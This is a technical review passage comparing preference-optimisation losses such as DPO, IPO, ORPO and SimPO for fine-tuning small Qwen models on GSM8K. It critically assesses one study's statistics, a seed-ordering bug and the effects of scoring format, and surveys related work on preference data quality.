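Gorbatovski and colleagues' proposed explanation is that ASFT's loss shifts the average score of a prompt's responses, which does nothing for the ranking and uses up capacity that the model could use on harder pairs. If a chosen response scores 3, a rejected one scores 1, and β = 1, a pairwise logistic loss pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each with a strength of 0.12. ASFT's loss pushes the chosen score up with a strength of only 0.05 and the rejected score down with a strength of 0.73, so much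 of its push lowers the average, although the pair is already in the right order.

In a toy experiment with tiny networks, the advantage of the pairwise loss appeared at intermediate sizes and disappeared once the network was large enough to learn both the ranking and the absolute values. A pairwise loss doesn't change when the log-likelihoods of both responses shift by the same amount. This property permits likelihood displacement, but it may therefore also help the model learn the ranking.

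### Twenty variants on one small model

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct separately with DPO and each of 19 other losses, using five seeds per loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The score is accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The table shows the losses most relevant to margins, length and likelihood. The middle columns describe each loss as originally published.

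| Loss | Reference model | Divides by length | Likelihood term | Accuracy | p against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | No | Yes | Yes | 53.89% | 0.013 |
| IPO | Yes | No | No | 52.36% | 0.061 |
| CPO | No | No | Yes | 51.43% | 0.219 |
| Hinge loss | Yes | No | No | 49.87% | 0.945 |
| DPO | Yes | No | No | 49.76% | – |
| AlphaPO | No | Yes | No | 41.68% | 0.020 |
| SimPO | No | Yes | No | 38.23% | below 0.0001 |

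With 19 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result 62% of the time. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. By this standard, SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, and no other variant differed significantly from it. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

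The hinge loss and DPO scored almost the same, so the shape of the loss mattered little here. Among the four losses without a reference model, the two with a likelihood term did slightly better than DPO, and the two without one did far worse. Length normalisation doesn't explain this pattern, because ORPO, AlphaPO and SimPO all use it. A likelihood term may matter most when nothing else keeps the policy close to its starting point.

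ORPO's lead may even owe little to its ranking term, since plain SFT reached 54.4% at this size in a separate set of runs. This small model apparently gained more from imitating good solutions than from learning from comparisons.

SimPO's result depends on an unusual setting. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while its recommended β is 2 to 2.5. The target margin (γ/β) was therefore 5, which requires a typical chosen token to be 148 times as probable as a typical rejected one. With such a small β, the gradient weight also keeps 96% of its value when the gap in average log-probability grows from 0 to 1, compared with 37% at β = 2 and γ = 1. The experiment shows that this setting is bad for a small model, but it does not test a well-tuned SimPO.

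### What five seeds can detect

ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's. The standard deviations were 0.6 and 2.3 points, which gives an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for the difference. With the same standard deviations, the difference would have had to exceed about 6 points to pass the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons. After that correction, the result is compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

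Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. But with five runs per group, that chance is only about 20% before the correction, and much lower after it. The study can rule out very large gains over DPO for most variants, but not gains of 2 or 3 points, about the size reported in many papers.

Changing the seed may also have had little effect on training, because a programming error kept the data in the same order every time. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. Identical models should give identical answers when they always pick the most probable token, yet the study reports different accuracies across the runs of every variant. It is therefore unclear what the spreads between runs measure, or what the p-values based on them mean.

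Li corrected the error and retrained five methods with three seeds each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run. Three seeds is a small sample, but IPO led by a similar amount in the larger experiment. These runs weaken the claim that no variant improves on DPO.

### Rankings that change with model size

Li also compared methods at four model sizes. One method, KTO, learns from single responses marked good or bad. The scoring rule in the last column also accepts answers that are not in the required format.

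| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, SimPO rises from last place to first at 7 billion parameters, and Li attributes the reversal to scale. But under flexible scoring SimPO is fourth, 4 points behind DPO, so format accounts for much of the change, as Li partly acknowledges. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, unlike the smaller models in the table. LoRA made little difference in a check at 3B, but Li did not run full fine-tuning at 7B.

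The drop at 3B is also mostly due to format. The untrained 3B model scored 62.9% under flexible scoring, and DPO lowered this to 42.9% while raising the strict score. DPO would therefore look like an improvement if only strict accuracy were compared.

The choice of method hardly affected performance on tasks outside the training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a set of competition problems, although their scores on GSM8K spanned 19 points. This suggests that a new loss needs testing on its intended task.

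### Whether the loss matters

Li's estimates suggest that loss design is secondary. Model scale has an effect of about 50 points, training online rather than offline about 9, and the choice of loss about 1. The ordering is plausible, but the figures are rough. Formatting problems distort the comparison between model sizes, and the 1-point estimate for the loss is hard to reconcile with SimPO's deficit of 11.5.

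*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study, offers some support under different conditions. It gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings, in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter model. DPO and IPO finished in the top group, alongside simple reinforcement learning methods and imitation of the best of several samples. However, its version of DPO collected new preferences during training, and the judge used to calculate win rates was only about 70% accurate, so small differences between offline losses would have been hard to see.

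Work on data also supports this position. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) builds 21 preference datasets from samples of different quality and finds that the choice of rejected response is critical. Results were best when the rejected response's reward was about two standard deviations below the prompt's average. Both findings can hold if rejected responses matter mainly when they are badly chosen. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that wrong labels push the policy towards worse responses, and no choice of margin or length exponent can correct that.

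The opposing view is that particular components matter in particular settings. *RainbowPO* (2024) added components to DPO one at a time and found length normalisation the most important. Adding a margin lowered the average of four win rates by 0.7 points. In *SimPO*'s ablation, a margin had clearly helped one of two models, but DPO already has an implicit margin, so a second one may add little.

The control experiment by Khorasani and colleagues leaves it in doubt whether length normalisation helps. Developers had already adopted length normalisation for Tülu 3 and a likelihood term for Llama 3, but those choices can't replace a controlled comparison.

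The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different choices. When training starts from a good SFT model, most differences between well-tuned pairwise losses are only a point or two, and improving the data would probably help more. A pointwise loss, a heavy likelihood term after SFT or an unsuitable β can reduce performance by far more.

It is uncertain how far this extends to larger models, since the largest one compared has 14 billion parameters. The advantage of pairwise losses grew with model size in both chat and mathematics, but if Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation is right, it will disappear again once a model is large enough for the task.
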